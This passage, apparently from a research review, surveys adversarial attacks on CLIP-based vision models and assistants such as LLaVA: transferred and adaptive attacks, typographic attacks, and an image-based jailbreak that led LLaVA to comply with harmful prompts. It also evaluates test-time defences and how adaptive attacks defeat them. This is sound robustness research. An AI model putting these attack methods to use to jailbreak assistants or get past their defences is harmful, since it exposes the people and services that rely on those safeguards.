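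*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives conditions under which a new task inherits robustness in a simplified network with one hidden layer. Each input combines a few features from a fixed set. If adversarial pretraining leaves each hidden unit responding to only one feature, then a classifier trained on unaltered pictures with those units fixed is also robust. The new task must also use the same set of features as the old one. Ordinary pretraining does not guarantee this robustness, because some networks that minimise the ordinary loss mix several features in one unit, which leaves the new classifier vulnerable.

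Both theories assume a fixed encoder, so they don't apply after full retraining. They also don't cover LLaVA, because its language model isn't a linear classifier. Extending the inequality to LLaVA would require replacing L(W) with a bound on how much a small change in the image features can change the language model's output. That bound could be very large, since changing one word of an answer can change all the words after it.

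### Closed models

Outsiders can't run these tests on commercial assistants, because the attack needs the model's gradients. They can instead make adversarial pictures on an open model and hope that these also fool the closed one. This works well when the two models share an encoder. Pictures that Schlarmann and colleagues made to fool OpenFlamingo with plain CLIP reduced LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 25.5, even though the two models have different language models. With FARE4 as its encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same pictures.

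Xu and colleagues made adversarial pictures on LLaVA and sent them to three closed models. ImageNet-D is a set of computer-generated pictures for classification.

| Model | ImageNet-D, attacked | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 81% |
| Claude | 61% | 82% |
| Gemini | 67% | 76% |

These scores don't show that the closed models are robust. Xu and colleagues don't list scores on the unaltered pictures alongside them, so we can't tell how much the attack reduced accuracy. Transferred attacks can also be weak even against undefended models. In another of their tests, which used pictures made on a different encoder, an undefended open assistant still scored 58% on ImageNet-D and 77% on VQAv2. Direct PGD attacks reduced undefended LLaVA to 25% and 45%, and stronger direct attacks reduce it almost to zero.

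OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have access to their models' gradients and could measure how the models perform under a direct attack. The scores from Xu and colleagues are not accompanied by any such measurements from the three companies, and it is unclear whether any of them publishes comparable figures.

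## Robustness to disturbances not used in training

Adversarial training prepares CLIP for small changes to every pixel that an attacker chooses to do the most harm. In use, a model also encounters stronger attacks, misleading labels, odd viewpoints and blurred photographs. The protection weakens as the disturbance becomes less like the training attack. On some naturally difficult pictures, adversarially trained models do far worse than the original CLIP.

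### Larger radii

The disturbance most similar to the training attack is the same attack with a larger radius. Schlarmann and colleagues tested models trained at radii of 2/255 and 4/255 against attacks of both sizes. The table gives averages over their 13 unseen datasets.

| Model | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |
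| TeCoA2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |

FARE2 loses 22.6 points when the radius doubles. Comparing it with FARE4 shows that about 11 of those points are lost because the larger radius is harder, and about 12 because FARE2 wasn't trained at it. For TeCoA2, the same calculation gives about 12 points for difficulty and 5 for lack of training, so TeCoA's protection extends further beyond its training radius than FARE's.

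Robustness transfers much better from a large radius to a small one than the reverse, because the large radius includes every change the small one allows. Under attacks at 2/255, FARE4 is even more accurate than FARE2, although it is less accurate on unaltered images.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried far larger radii in a jailbreak attack, which aims to make an assistant comply with harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. They optimised pictures to jailbreak LLaVA and then counted how many of 40 harmful prompts it complied with.

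| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE4 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With the robust encoders, the attack produces almost no extra harmful answers up to 32/255, eight times their training radius. This result probably overstates their robustness. In the forced-sentence test by Wang and colleagues, the team behind ΔCLIP, an attack at 16/255 made LLaVA with FARE4 print the attacker's exact words in 65% of cases. An attacker with that much control over the output could presumably get more than two extra harmful answers. Schlarmann and colleagues call their jailbreak test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

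### Few pixels, large changes

The ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every colour value slightly. Another attacker might change a few values a lot, which an ℓ2 limit allows because it restricts only the combined size of the changes. For a picture with d colour values, the two norms are related by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

With 150,528 colour values, √d is about 388. If a model withstands every change with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 4/255, the left-hand inequality guarantees that it also withstands every change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 4/255, or about 0.016. This guarantee is very weak. Changing just 100 colour values by a tenth of their range, or about 25/255 each, gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, and each of those changes is about six times the ℓ∞ limit.

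A network may resist much more than the guarantee covers, but only attacks under an ℓ2 limit can show how much more. Schlarmann and colleagues focus on ℓ∞ attacks, as most work on CLIP does, so their scores don't measure how well FARE and TeCoA handle changes concentrated in a few pixels.

### Writing in the picture

If someone sticks a label reading "cat" on a dog, CLIP may classify the picture as a cat. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It changes only a small part of the image, and anyone with a pen can do it without gradients or knowledge of the model's weights.

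The attack works because CLIP learned to read. Pictures on the internet often contain words that also appear in their captions, such as those on signs, packages and book covers, so reading them helps CLIP match a picture to its text. Some units in the network respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Adding the word "cat" to a picture therefore moves the picture's embedding towards the embedding of "a photo of a cat", which the zero-shot classifier compares it with. Training an ordinary ImageNet classifier does not reward reading in this way.

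Another team, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), built two test sets for this weakness in the pilot study *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, they picked a wrong class at random and printed its name on the picture at eight fixed positions. They did the same at four positions on CIFAR10's 10,000 small test pictures. The success rate in the next table is the share of pictures that a model assigned to the printed class. The standard models are classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels.

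| Network | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, success rate | CIFAR10, accuracy | CIFAR10, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 68.7% | 0.03% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 22.6% | 40.4% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 75.0% | 0.02% | 65.1% | 3.7% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 45.1% | 13.1% | 17.1% | 77.5% |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because the printed words also cover part of the picture and can cause errors that way. The standard ResNet-50 classifies only 13.9% of the CIFAR10 pictures correctly, but its errors don't favor the printed class. If it picked its wrong answers at random among the nine wrong classes, it would choose the printed class on 9.6% of all pictures, and the measured rate is 8.2%. On ImageNet, the rate expected by chance is 0.03%, which matches the standard ResNet-50's measured rate. CLIP chooses the printed class hundreds of times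 more often than that, so it is following the words.

Increasing the model's size does not solve the problem. A much larger ResNet version of CLIP, which classifies 70.7% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, labeled 50.2% of the altered ones with the word printed on them. Wang and colleagues also found that replacing the usual "a photo of a" templates with automatically learned wording made little difference.

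Adversarial training does not train CLIP to ignore words, because a change of 4/255 is too small to write a legible label over a picture. The visible text that emerged in attacks on Δ²LLaVA is consistent with this. Once training has made a model resistant to hidden changes, adding text is apparently the most effective way left to change its output.

### An audit of robust CLIP on naturally hard pictures

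Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested directly whether robust CLIP handles writing and other natural difficulties better than plain CLIP. Their audit, from April 2026, covers 22 models. Six are robust versions of CLIP (four FARE and two TeCoA), and four are plain versions. The other twelve belong to the SigLIP2, PaLiGemma2 and BLIP2 families of image-text models. The team used three kinds of difficult picture:

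- **Misleading writing.** RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs of objects in 100 categories with a printed or handwritten wrong label physically attached. The team also printed wrong class names on ImageNet pictures.
- **ImageNet-A.** This is a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs that people recognise about 90% of the time. Its creators kept a photograph only if ResNet-50 models gave the correct class a probability below 15%.
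- **Strange scenes.** A search program evolved prompts for an image generator, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", and favoured those whose pictures fooled a classifier but still matched the name of the animal.

In zero-shot classification, robust CLIP scored 31.6% on RTA-100 and 34.2% on ImageNet-A, both lower than plain CLIP's scores. Plain CLIP scored only 38.3% on the strange scenes, where it had ten animals to choose from. SigLIP2 did best in nearly every test. The team also tested segmentation, in which the model marks the region a phrase describes, and question answering. They conclude that robust CLIP does worse than plain CLIP in most cases and that adversarial fine-tuning can amplify natural weaknesses.

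"Amplify" may be too strong for the result on writing. FARE and TeCoA lower CLIP's accuracy on most unaltered pictures outside ImageNet. RTA-100's photographs are also from outside ImageNet, so robust CLIP could score lower on them without being any more likely to answer with the written label. Testing it on photographs of the same objects without labels would distinguish between these explanations, and so would measuring the share of its answers that match the label. Heat maps from the audit suggest that robust CLIP spreads its attention more evenly than plain CLIP but still responds to the writing.

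In the segmentation comparison, Jia and colleagues attached a decoder designed for CLIP's features to each CLIP encoder. If the decoder was trained on plain CLIP's features, it put the robust encoders at a disadvantage, because adversarial fine-tuning changes an encoder's features.

### Effective and relative robustness

ImageNet-A is one of several test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the kind of picture. A model that is better at everything usually scores higher on these sets too, so a high score doesn't show by itself that the model copes unusually well with the change. Researchers therefore use two measures. Write acc₁ for a model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ for its accuracy on the changed pictures, and β for the trend line that predicts acc₂ from acc₁ among standard ImageNet models. Then

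$$\text{effective robustness of } m = \mathrm{acc}_2(m) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(m))$$

$$\text{relative robustness of } m' = \mathrm{acc}_2(m') - \mathrm{acc}_2(m)$$

where m′ is the model that results from applying some robustness method to m.

In an invented example, standard models score 20 points lower on sketches than on ImageNet. Model m scores 75% on ImageNet and 55% on sketches, as this trend predicts, so its effective robustness is 0. After special training, it scores 65% on ImageNet and 52% on sketches. The trend now predicts 45% on sketches, so effective robustness has risen to 7 points. Relative robustness is −3 points, because accuracy on sketches fell from 55% to 52%. A method is a clear improvement only if it raises both effective and relative robustness.

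In their pilot study, Wang and colleagues summarise Radford and colleagues' claim that zero-shot CLIP matched a standard model's accuracy on ImageNet while closing up to 75% of the robustness gap. This gap is the accuracy a model loses when the pictures change.

### Natural and synthetic changes in the pilot study

The pilot study tested this claim on more networks and more kinds of disturbance. It used seven natural changes (unmodified pictures of a different kind), three synthetic changes (altered ImageNet pictures) and 11 attacks, including the typographic attack. The table compares CLIP with standard ImageNet models of the same architecture. The natural column shows the average of the seven scores, and ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

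| Network | ImageNet | Seven natural changes | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 78.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4% | 53.9% | 40.3% |

With ResNet-50, CLIP is 16 points behind on ImageNet but 9 points ahead on pictures with natural changes. With ViT-B/32, its lead on these pictures is only 1.5 points and comes entirely from two datasets. It is 24.6 points ahead on ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons and 9.9 ahead on sketches, but behind on the other five datasets. The pilot study states that CLIP improves relative robustness on every natural change except ImageNetV2, but its scores for ViT-B/32 do not support this.

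CLIP is less accurate than the standard model on synthetic changes in every comparison. Much of this gap is explained by CLIP's lower original accuracy, although Wang and colleagues describe it as reduced robustness. With ViT-B/32, corruption lowers CLIP's accuracy by 23 points and the standard model's by 28, and both keep about 64% of their original accuracy. With ResNet-50, however, CLIP keeps 45%, compared with 51% for the standard model.

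ImageNet-P gives clearer evidence against CLIP. It shows a model a series of slightly different versions of one picture and counts how often the model's answer changes. With both networks, CLIP's answer changed about twice as often as the standard model's. This is worrying because the changes to the picture are mild, such as small rotations or a little more blur.

### How much is overlap with the training data?

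CLIP may do well on natural changes partly because its web training data contained paintings and sketches similar to the test images. That data is unlikely to include the artificially damaged pictures in ImageNet-C.

To test whether CLIP's natural robustness comes from overlap between its training data and the test sets, Wang and colleagues compared the test sets with YFCC100M, a public photo collection that supplied part of that training data. They used a CLIP encoder to compute similarity, removed every test picture too similar to one in YFCC100M, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic set. They also searched Google Images with pictures from ImageNetV2 and found very similar or identical ones online. They conclude that overlap explains CLIP's natural robustness "at least in part".

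The direction of the result fits that conclusion, but the test has a weakness. Pictures that resemble many photographs on the web are also likely to be typical and easy, so removing them could lower accuracy even for a model that had never seen them. Running the same check on a standard ImageNet model would show how much of the drop comes from removing easy pictures. ImageNetV2 is also poorly suited to explaining CLIP's advantage, since CLIP scores below the standard models on it. The paintings and sketches, on which CLIP gains most, would be more informative.

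### What adversarial fine-tuning costs on natural changes

Adversarial fine-tuning removes much of CLIP's natural robustness. Wang and colleagues measured clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an adversarial attack, on five changed versions of ImageNet for the ViT-L/14 encoder and for their own ΔCLIP.

| Dataset | What changes | CLIP | FARE4 | TeCoA4 | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | nothing | 75.5% | 70.8% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
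| ImageNetV2 | new photographs | 69.8% | 62.2% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, sculptures | 87.8% | 80.2% | 74.4% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 59.6% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 68.3% |
| ObjectNet | viewpoints and backgrounds | 68.9% | 43.9% | 39.6% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | selected hard photographs | 70.8% | 23.7% | 19.8% | 46.1% |

TeCoA4 is almost as accurate on ImageNet as the original CLIP, so the trend line predicts almost the same score for both on any changed dataset. Nearly all of TeCoA4's 51-point loss on ImageNet-A is therefore a loss of effective robustness, and the full 51 points are a loss of relative robustness. Someone who checked only ImageNet accuracy would conclude that the fine-tuning had done little harm.

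The drop in accuracy also grows with the training radius. FARE2 scores 40.6% on ImageNet-A and TeCoA2 scores 32.5%, both well above the versions trained at 4/255. TeCoA2 is an especially clear case of overfitting, because its accuracy rose to 80.1% on ordinary ImageNet but fell by more than half on ImageNet-A.

Accuracy falls much less with changes in style than with changes in viewpoint or with difficult images. FARE4 loses 3 points on sketches but 25 on ObjectNet and 47 on ImageNet-A. One possible reason is that ImageNet-A's creators selected photographs that networks trained on ImageNet get wrong, so a model that learns more of ImageNet's particular patterns should fail on more of them. FARE4 and TeCoA4 both trained on ImageNet pictures, and TeCoA4, which also used the labels, loses more. This can't be the full explanation, because losses are also large on ObjectNet, whose pictures nobody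 selected to make this section's models fail.

### Blur, flips and resampling in current assistants

Everyday disturbances remain a problem for recent assistants. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (March 2026) tested 11 open-weight assistants from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, 42 of them at three strengths and 7 simply on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Their main results cover the nine assistants that answer without a special reasoning mode.

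Most settings do little harm, and a few do a great deal. These are the average losses on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures on which the nine assistants score 85% to 91% without any disturbance:

| Alteration | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Darkening, strong | 1.6 points |
| Conversion to grey | 3.2 points |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 points |
| Glass blur, mild | 8.1 points |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 points |
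| Upside-down flip | 10.3 points |

Strong resampling lowered scores the most for all nine, by 26 to 34 points. Strong elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, lowered them by 23 to 29. Strong JPEG compression lowered scores in the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families by less than one point on average. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the encoders depend on the arrangement of pixels inside each small patch, which warping and resampling disturb but darkening does not. They did not test this explanation directly.

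Some of the losses are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues kept the expected answers fixed, but flipping a picture can change the correct answer to a question about what is on the left or above something else, so an assistant that describes the flipped picture accurately would lose marks. Mild glass blur also did more harm than strong glass blur. They take this as a sign that how damaged a picture looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model, but it could also mean that their "mild" setting does not actually distort pictures less than their "strong" one.

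A robust score can also mean that an assistant hardly uses the picture. To detect this, Saxena and colleagues subtract accuracy without the picture from accuracy with it, and call the difference visual gain. They then express each loss as a share of that gain:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{accuracy lost to the alteration}}{\text{accuracy with picture} - \text{accuracy without picture}}$$

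Molmo2-8B scores 88.4% on MMBench with the pictures and 40.0% without them, a gain of 48.4 points. Strong resampling of the pictures lowers its score by 33.9 points, or 70% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, the pictures add only 11.9 points on average, so damaging them has much less room to lower the score. Qwen3-VL-4B even scored slightly better on average with damaged pictures there, which is better evidence that the questions depend little on the pictures than that the model is robust.

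Larger assistants were not consistently more robust. On MMBench, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of settings. InternVL3.5 did so in 9.8% of settings at 4 billion parameters and 9.0% at 14 billion. None of the 11 assistants uses a FARE or TeCoA encoder, so the benchmark can't show whether adversarial training would improve or reduce robustness to warping.

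### Which kinds of robustness go together

Robustness within a large radius includes robustness within every smaller one, but a model can be robust to natural changes and still be vulnerable to attacks. In the pilot study, the standard ViT-B/32 and CLIP's ViT-B/32 did about equally well on natural changes. Yet when Wang and colleagues searched for the smallest change that fooled each model, the median was 1.2 colour steps for the standard model and 0.2 for CLIP. At 8/255, an attack that uses only the model's outputs reduced accuracy to 72.0% for the standard model and 41.0% for CLIP. Their different accuracies before the attack can't explain this gap, because the standard model kept 91% of its original accuracy and CLIP only 65%.

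Resistance to visible text in an image seems to be another separate kind of robustness. Standard classifiers ignore printed words but fail under gradient-based attacks, while Δ²LLaVA resists imperceptible pixel changes of up to 4/255 but can still be steered by visible text.

When a natural change and an attack occur together, accuracy falls further than their separate effects would suggest. FARE4 keeps half of its clean accuracy on ImageNet under attacks at 4/255. If it also kept half on ImageNet-A, it would score about 12% under attack, but it scores 2.6%. TeCoA4 scores 3.0%. The models probably classify many of the hard photographs they do recognise by only a small margin, so a small perturbation changes their answer.

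Robustness to attacks conflicts with natural robustness in FARE4 and TeCoA4, but the cause may be fine-tuning on ImageNet rather than adversarial training itself. ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained on web data from the start, beats the original CLIP on sketches and on ImageNet-R but trails it by 25 points on ImageNet-A. OpenCLIP, which also learned from public web data but without adversarial training, scores 46.5% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as ΔCLIP's 46.1%. The two models differ in size, image resolution and data, so their similar scores only weakly suggest that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy on hard photographs. Training ΔCLIP's network on the same data without attacks would isolate the effect of adversarial training.

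## Defences added at inference and what the attacker knows

Adversarial fine-tuning lowers CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images, especially difficult photographs. Test-time defences are meant to avoid this loss by keeping CLIP's trained weights and correcting each image, or its embedding, when the model classifies it. Some have reported accuracies under attack far above those of fine-tuned models, but usually against an attacker who prepared the images on plain CLIP, unaware of the defence. Most of this accuracy disappears when the attack takes the defence into account.

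### Test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues built their 2025 defence on an oddity that they call false stability. When they added a little random noise to pictures that PGD had already altered, the embeddings moved less than those of unaltered pictures did. Test-time counterattack (TTC) treats this unusual stillness as a sign of an attack:

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 to the picture x.
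2. Embed the picture with and without the noise, and compute how far the embedding moved relative to its length.
3. If the result, τ, is 0.2 or more, assume that nobody has attacked the picture, and classify the noisy version.
4. If τ is below 0.2, start from the noise and take two PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from its current position. The total change to the picture stays within 4/255.
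5. Average the starting noise and the results of the two steps, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%. Add this average to the picture and classify it.

In symbols, the test in steps 2 and 3 uses

$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

If an embedding of length 10 moves by 2.5, τ is 0.25 and no counterattack follows. If it moves by 1.5, τ is 0.15 and the counterattack begins.

The counterattack doesn't use the class names, so it can't move the embedding toward the right class, only away from a position that is probably wrong. This can work because an attack at 1/255 moves the picture only slightly from the original, which CLIP may have classified correctly, and the counterattack can move it up to four times as far.

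Xing and colleagues argue that false stability arises because PGD moves a picture along the directions to which its embedding responds most, while random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. This explanation is partial at best, because random noise has only a tiny component in any given direction for unaltered pictures too. The signal also varies between datasets. Kim and Um measured it on 20 datasets in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) and found that it could rise, fall or level off as the attack became stronger.

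With CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, TTC raised average accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, while clean accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 59.8%. In the same comparison, TeCoA and FARE encoders fine-tuned on TinyImageNet reached 26.5% and 20.0% under attack. A much simpler defence, averaging CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped versions of each picture, reached 33.3%, although this varied by about 4 points between runs.

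On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 59.3% with random noise alone but 49.4% with TTC, so the test for false stability must have wrongly triggered counterattacks on many unaltered pictures. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased average accuracy under attack to 44.5% but reduced average clean accuracy to 47.8%.

Against attacks of radius 4/255, TTC averaged 20.6% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for plain CLIP. For this test, Xing and colleagues increased the counterattack from two steps to five, which lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet to 34.0%. They recommend no more than three steps when the attack radius is unknown, as it would be for an operator. The five-step setting therefore relied on some knowledge of the attack, in a test where the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

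### Correcting the prompt, the embedding or several views

R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) adjusts the text prompt separately for each picture. It makes many altered copies of the picture, 64 in one common setting, and updates the prompt's vectors with a gradient step that makes CLIP's prediction for each copy more decisive. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings lie close to those of other copies. Kim and Um measured an average accuracy of 37.5% across ten datasets for R-TPT under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255.

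*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the picture's embedding directly. It embeds the picture, a mirrored copy and four slightly rotated copies, then measures how far and in what direction each copy's embedding shifts from the original's. Flips and rotations tend to weaken an attack, so the shifts should point in much the same direction if the picture was attacked and scatter if it was unaltered. If the shifts agree closely enough (an average cosine above 0.85 with their mean), ATAC moves the original embedding by seven times the average shift, in the direction meant to undo the attack. This takes five extra passes through the image encoder and no gradients.

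Kim and Um's own method, MAC, extends TTC to two views of the picture. It runs four counterattack steps on each view, with a limit of 8/255, and averages the views' similarities to the class texts. MAC scales the counterattack by how far a small rotation, shift or blur moves each view's embedding, rather than switching it on or off. Without the small rotations, shifts and changes of scale applied to the picture, MAC's accuracy under attack fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

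ReACT-CLIP tries to match the correction to the strength of the attack. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, add weak noise and then strong noise to a picture and measure how much further the strong noise moves the embedding. The larger the relative increase r, the more noise the method uses in its correction:

$$\sigma(x) = 0.03 + 0.042\, r(x)$$

The defence averages the embeddings of several copies of the picture with noise of size σ, then moves the original embedding towards this average and past it. A separate test uses r and the change in predicted probabilities after a slight spatial alteration to decide whether to correct the picture. The team reports about 60% accuracy on 12 datasets at every radius from 1/255 to 16/255.

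The constants 0.03 and 0.042 were chosen by running ten-step PGD on Caltech256 at four radii. Caltech256 is also one of the 12 test datasets, and the 60% figure was measured with ten-step PGD, so that figure isn't evidence of how the defence performs against a wholly unfamiliar attack.

In *Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that changes CLIP slightly, so it isn't strictly a test-time defence. They measured how PGD shifts one layer's activity for 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then edited that layer's weights so that a similar shift produces a strong, recognisable response. If the response to a new picture exceeds a threshold, the method takes two steps away from the current embedding, as TTC does, and one step towards the typical activity for unaltered pictures. ImageNet is also one of the 16 test datasets, so at least that score isn't for an unseen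 dataset.

The next table gives average scores for the methods with a known encoder. The R-TPT scores are Kim and Um's.

| Defence | Encoder | Datasets | Attack | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | ViT-B/32 | 16 | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 59.8% | 39.2% |
| TTC | ViT-B/32 | 16 | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 56.0% | 20.6% |
| R-TPT | ViT-B/32 | 10 | PGD, 100 steps, 4/255 | 59.3% | 37.5% |
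| MAC | ViT-B/32 | 10 | PGD, 100 steps, 4/255 | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| ATAC | ViT-B/32 | 13 | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 60.2% | 80.9% |
| Backdoor as Probe | ViT-B/16 | 16 | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | – | 52.3% |

Plain CLIP scored at most 2.7% under attack in each of these tests.

### The attack was computed on a different system

The central objection to these scores is that the attacker was trying to fool plain CLIP, while the evaluator measured the accuracy of CLIP with a defence. Write L_CLIP for the loss of plain CLIP and L_D for the loss of the whole system, including the defence. An attacker who knows only the model looks for

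$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(z,y)$$

and an attacker who knows the whole system looks for

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{D}(z,y)$$

Robust accuracy requires the deployed system to be right on every permitted picture, so the relevant attacker is one who knows the whole system. A score against an attacker who knows only the model is an upper bound on robust accuracy, possibly a very loose one. Malik and colleagues state that their attack "does not observe the defensive intervention". Xing and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does at test time.

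ATAC's scores show how loose the bound can be. On Country211, where the model guesses which country a photograph was taken in, ATAC is right on 16.5% of unaltered pictures and 65.6% of attacked ones. Its averages over all 13 datasets are 60.2% and 80.9%. Leaving every picture unaltered would therefore have been a stronger attack than PGD.

Su and Balogh offer a convincing explanation. PGD uses the correct label to compute the direction in which it pushes the embedding, so that direction contains information about the label. ATAC estimates the direction and reverses it, which recovers information that the attacker supplied by accident. To test this, they varied the attack on plain CLIP and averaged the results over six datasets.

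| Attack on plain CLIP | Plain CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong answer | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| PGD without labels, to move the embedding as far as possible | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

ATAC's accuracy rises when the attacker is allowed much larger changes to the image, which can't happen with true robust accuracy. Accuracy falls when the attack reveals less about the correct label, by about a third if PGD stops at the first wrong answer and by more than half if the attack uses no labels or targets a chosen wrong class. None of these attackers knows about ATAC, so the 81.4% figure is unreliable even for an attacker who knows only the model.

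ReACT-CLIP's steady 60% from 1/255 to 16/255 calls for similar caution. The sixteenfold increase in radius gives the attacker almost no advantage, most likely because the attack isn't making effective use of the larger perturbations against the defended system.

Kim and Um found that another attack on plain CLIP was much more effective than PGD. It randomly resizes the image at each step, so the result depends less on the exact position of each pixel. It lowered MAC's accuracy from 45.2% under PGD to 21.3%, and R-TPT's from 37.5% to 20.8%. Both defences rely on altered copies of the image, and an attack that still works after resizing is more likely to work after those alterations too. AutoAttack, usually the stricter test, left MAC at 47.4% because it also targeted plain CLIP rather than the defended system.

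A longer attack also seems to hurt TTC. Kim and Um report 6.8% accuracy for TTC under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, compared with the 20.6% that Xing and colleagues found with ten steps. But Kim and Um probably ran the two-step version of TTC, since clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 10.4 points in their test, and Xing and colleagues report drops of 10.3 points for two steps and 25.7 for five. The lower score may therefore come partly from a weaker counterattack.

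### Which attacker fits which deployment

An attacker who posts altered pictures online to mislead any search engine, filter or assistant built on CLIP may plausibly know only the model. Anyone can download CLIP's weights, but an outsider can't see which defences each operator has added. If the operator keeps the defence secret and the attacker gets no feedback, scores against attacks computed on plain CLIP are relevant, provided evaluators try several such attacks and not just PGD.

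The assumption that the attacker does not know the defence fails for software that runs on the attacker's own phone or computer, for open-source products, and for attacks by insiders. It is also risky for an operator who uses a published defence. Xing and colleagues, Kim and Um, and Malik and colleagues have all released their code, so an attacker can try each method in turn.

Many services fall between these cases. An attacker may not know how a content filter works but can submit hundreds of pictures and see which ones it lets through. The attacker can, with enough attempts, find pictures that fool the whole system without learning which defence it uses. A filter that fraudsters or spammers have reason to defeat needs testing against an attacker with full knowledge, but a private photo library probably doesn't.

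### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and accounts for it when computing the attack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack might defeat TTC. They cite *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses* (Croce and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences for conventional classifiers.

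They also describe how to attack TTC. The difficulty is that TTC contains a PGD run of its own, so the attacker would have to compute gradients through all of its steps. Their solution is to approximate the counterattack by a single step of size η from random noise δ₀:

$$D(z) \approx z + \delta_0 + \eta\, \nabla_\delta \big\|\phi(z+\delta)-\phi(z)\big\|_2 \Big|_{\delta=\delta_0}$$

The attacker then runs PGD on z to make CLIP misclassify D(z), the image after the counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe this attack but report no scores for it.

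Su and Balogh tested both TTC and ATAC with adaptive attacks at 4/255. Against ATAC, they used two strategies:

- **Lure** makes the shifts of the flipped and rotated copies agree, so that ATAC corrects the embedding, and chooses the picture so that the corrected embedding gives a wrong answer.
- **Avoid** keeps the shifts scattered, so that ATAC leaves the embedding alone, and fools plain CLIP.

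They attacked TTC with two corresponding strategies, one of which they attribute to Xing and colleagues. Kim and Um designed an adaptive attack on MAC. At each step, the attack computes the loss by running the full defence, but calculates the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged, because some operations in MAC have no usable gradient.

| Defence | Datasets | PGD on plain CLIP | Adaptive attack |
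|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 6 | 16.5% | 1.1% (lure), 2.4% (avoid) |
| ATAC | 6 | 79.7% | 7.7% (lure), 24.6% (avoid) |
| MAC | 10 | 45.2% | 17.5% |

The averages for TTC and ATAC are calculated from Su and Balogh's scores for each dataset. Their printed averages differ slightly (76.7%, 7.2% and 24.3% for ATAC), but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

All three defences lose most of their apparent robustness. On OxfordPets, the lure attack lowers ATAC's robustness from 87.5% to 10.8% and TTC's from 24.6% to zero. Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining robustness nontrivial and note that an adaptive attack takes longer on ATAC than on TTC. But the attack on ATAC still takes only 0.65 seconds per image, which is unlikely to deter an attacker.

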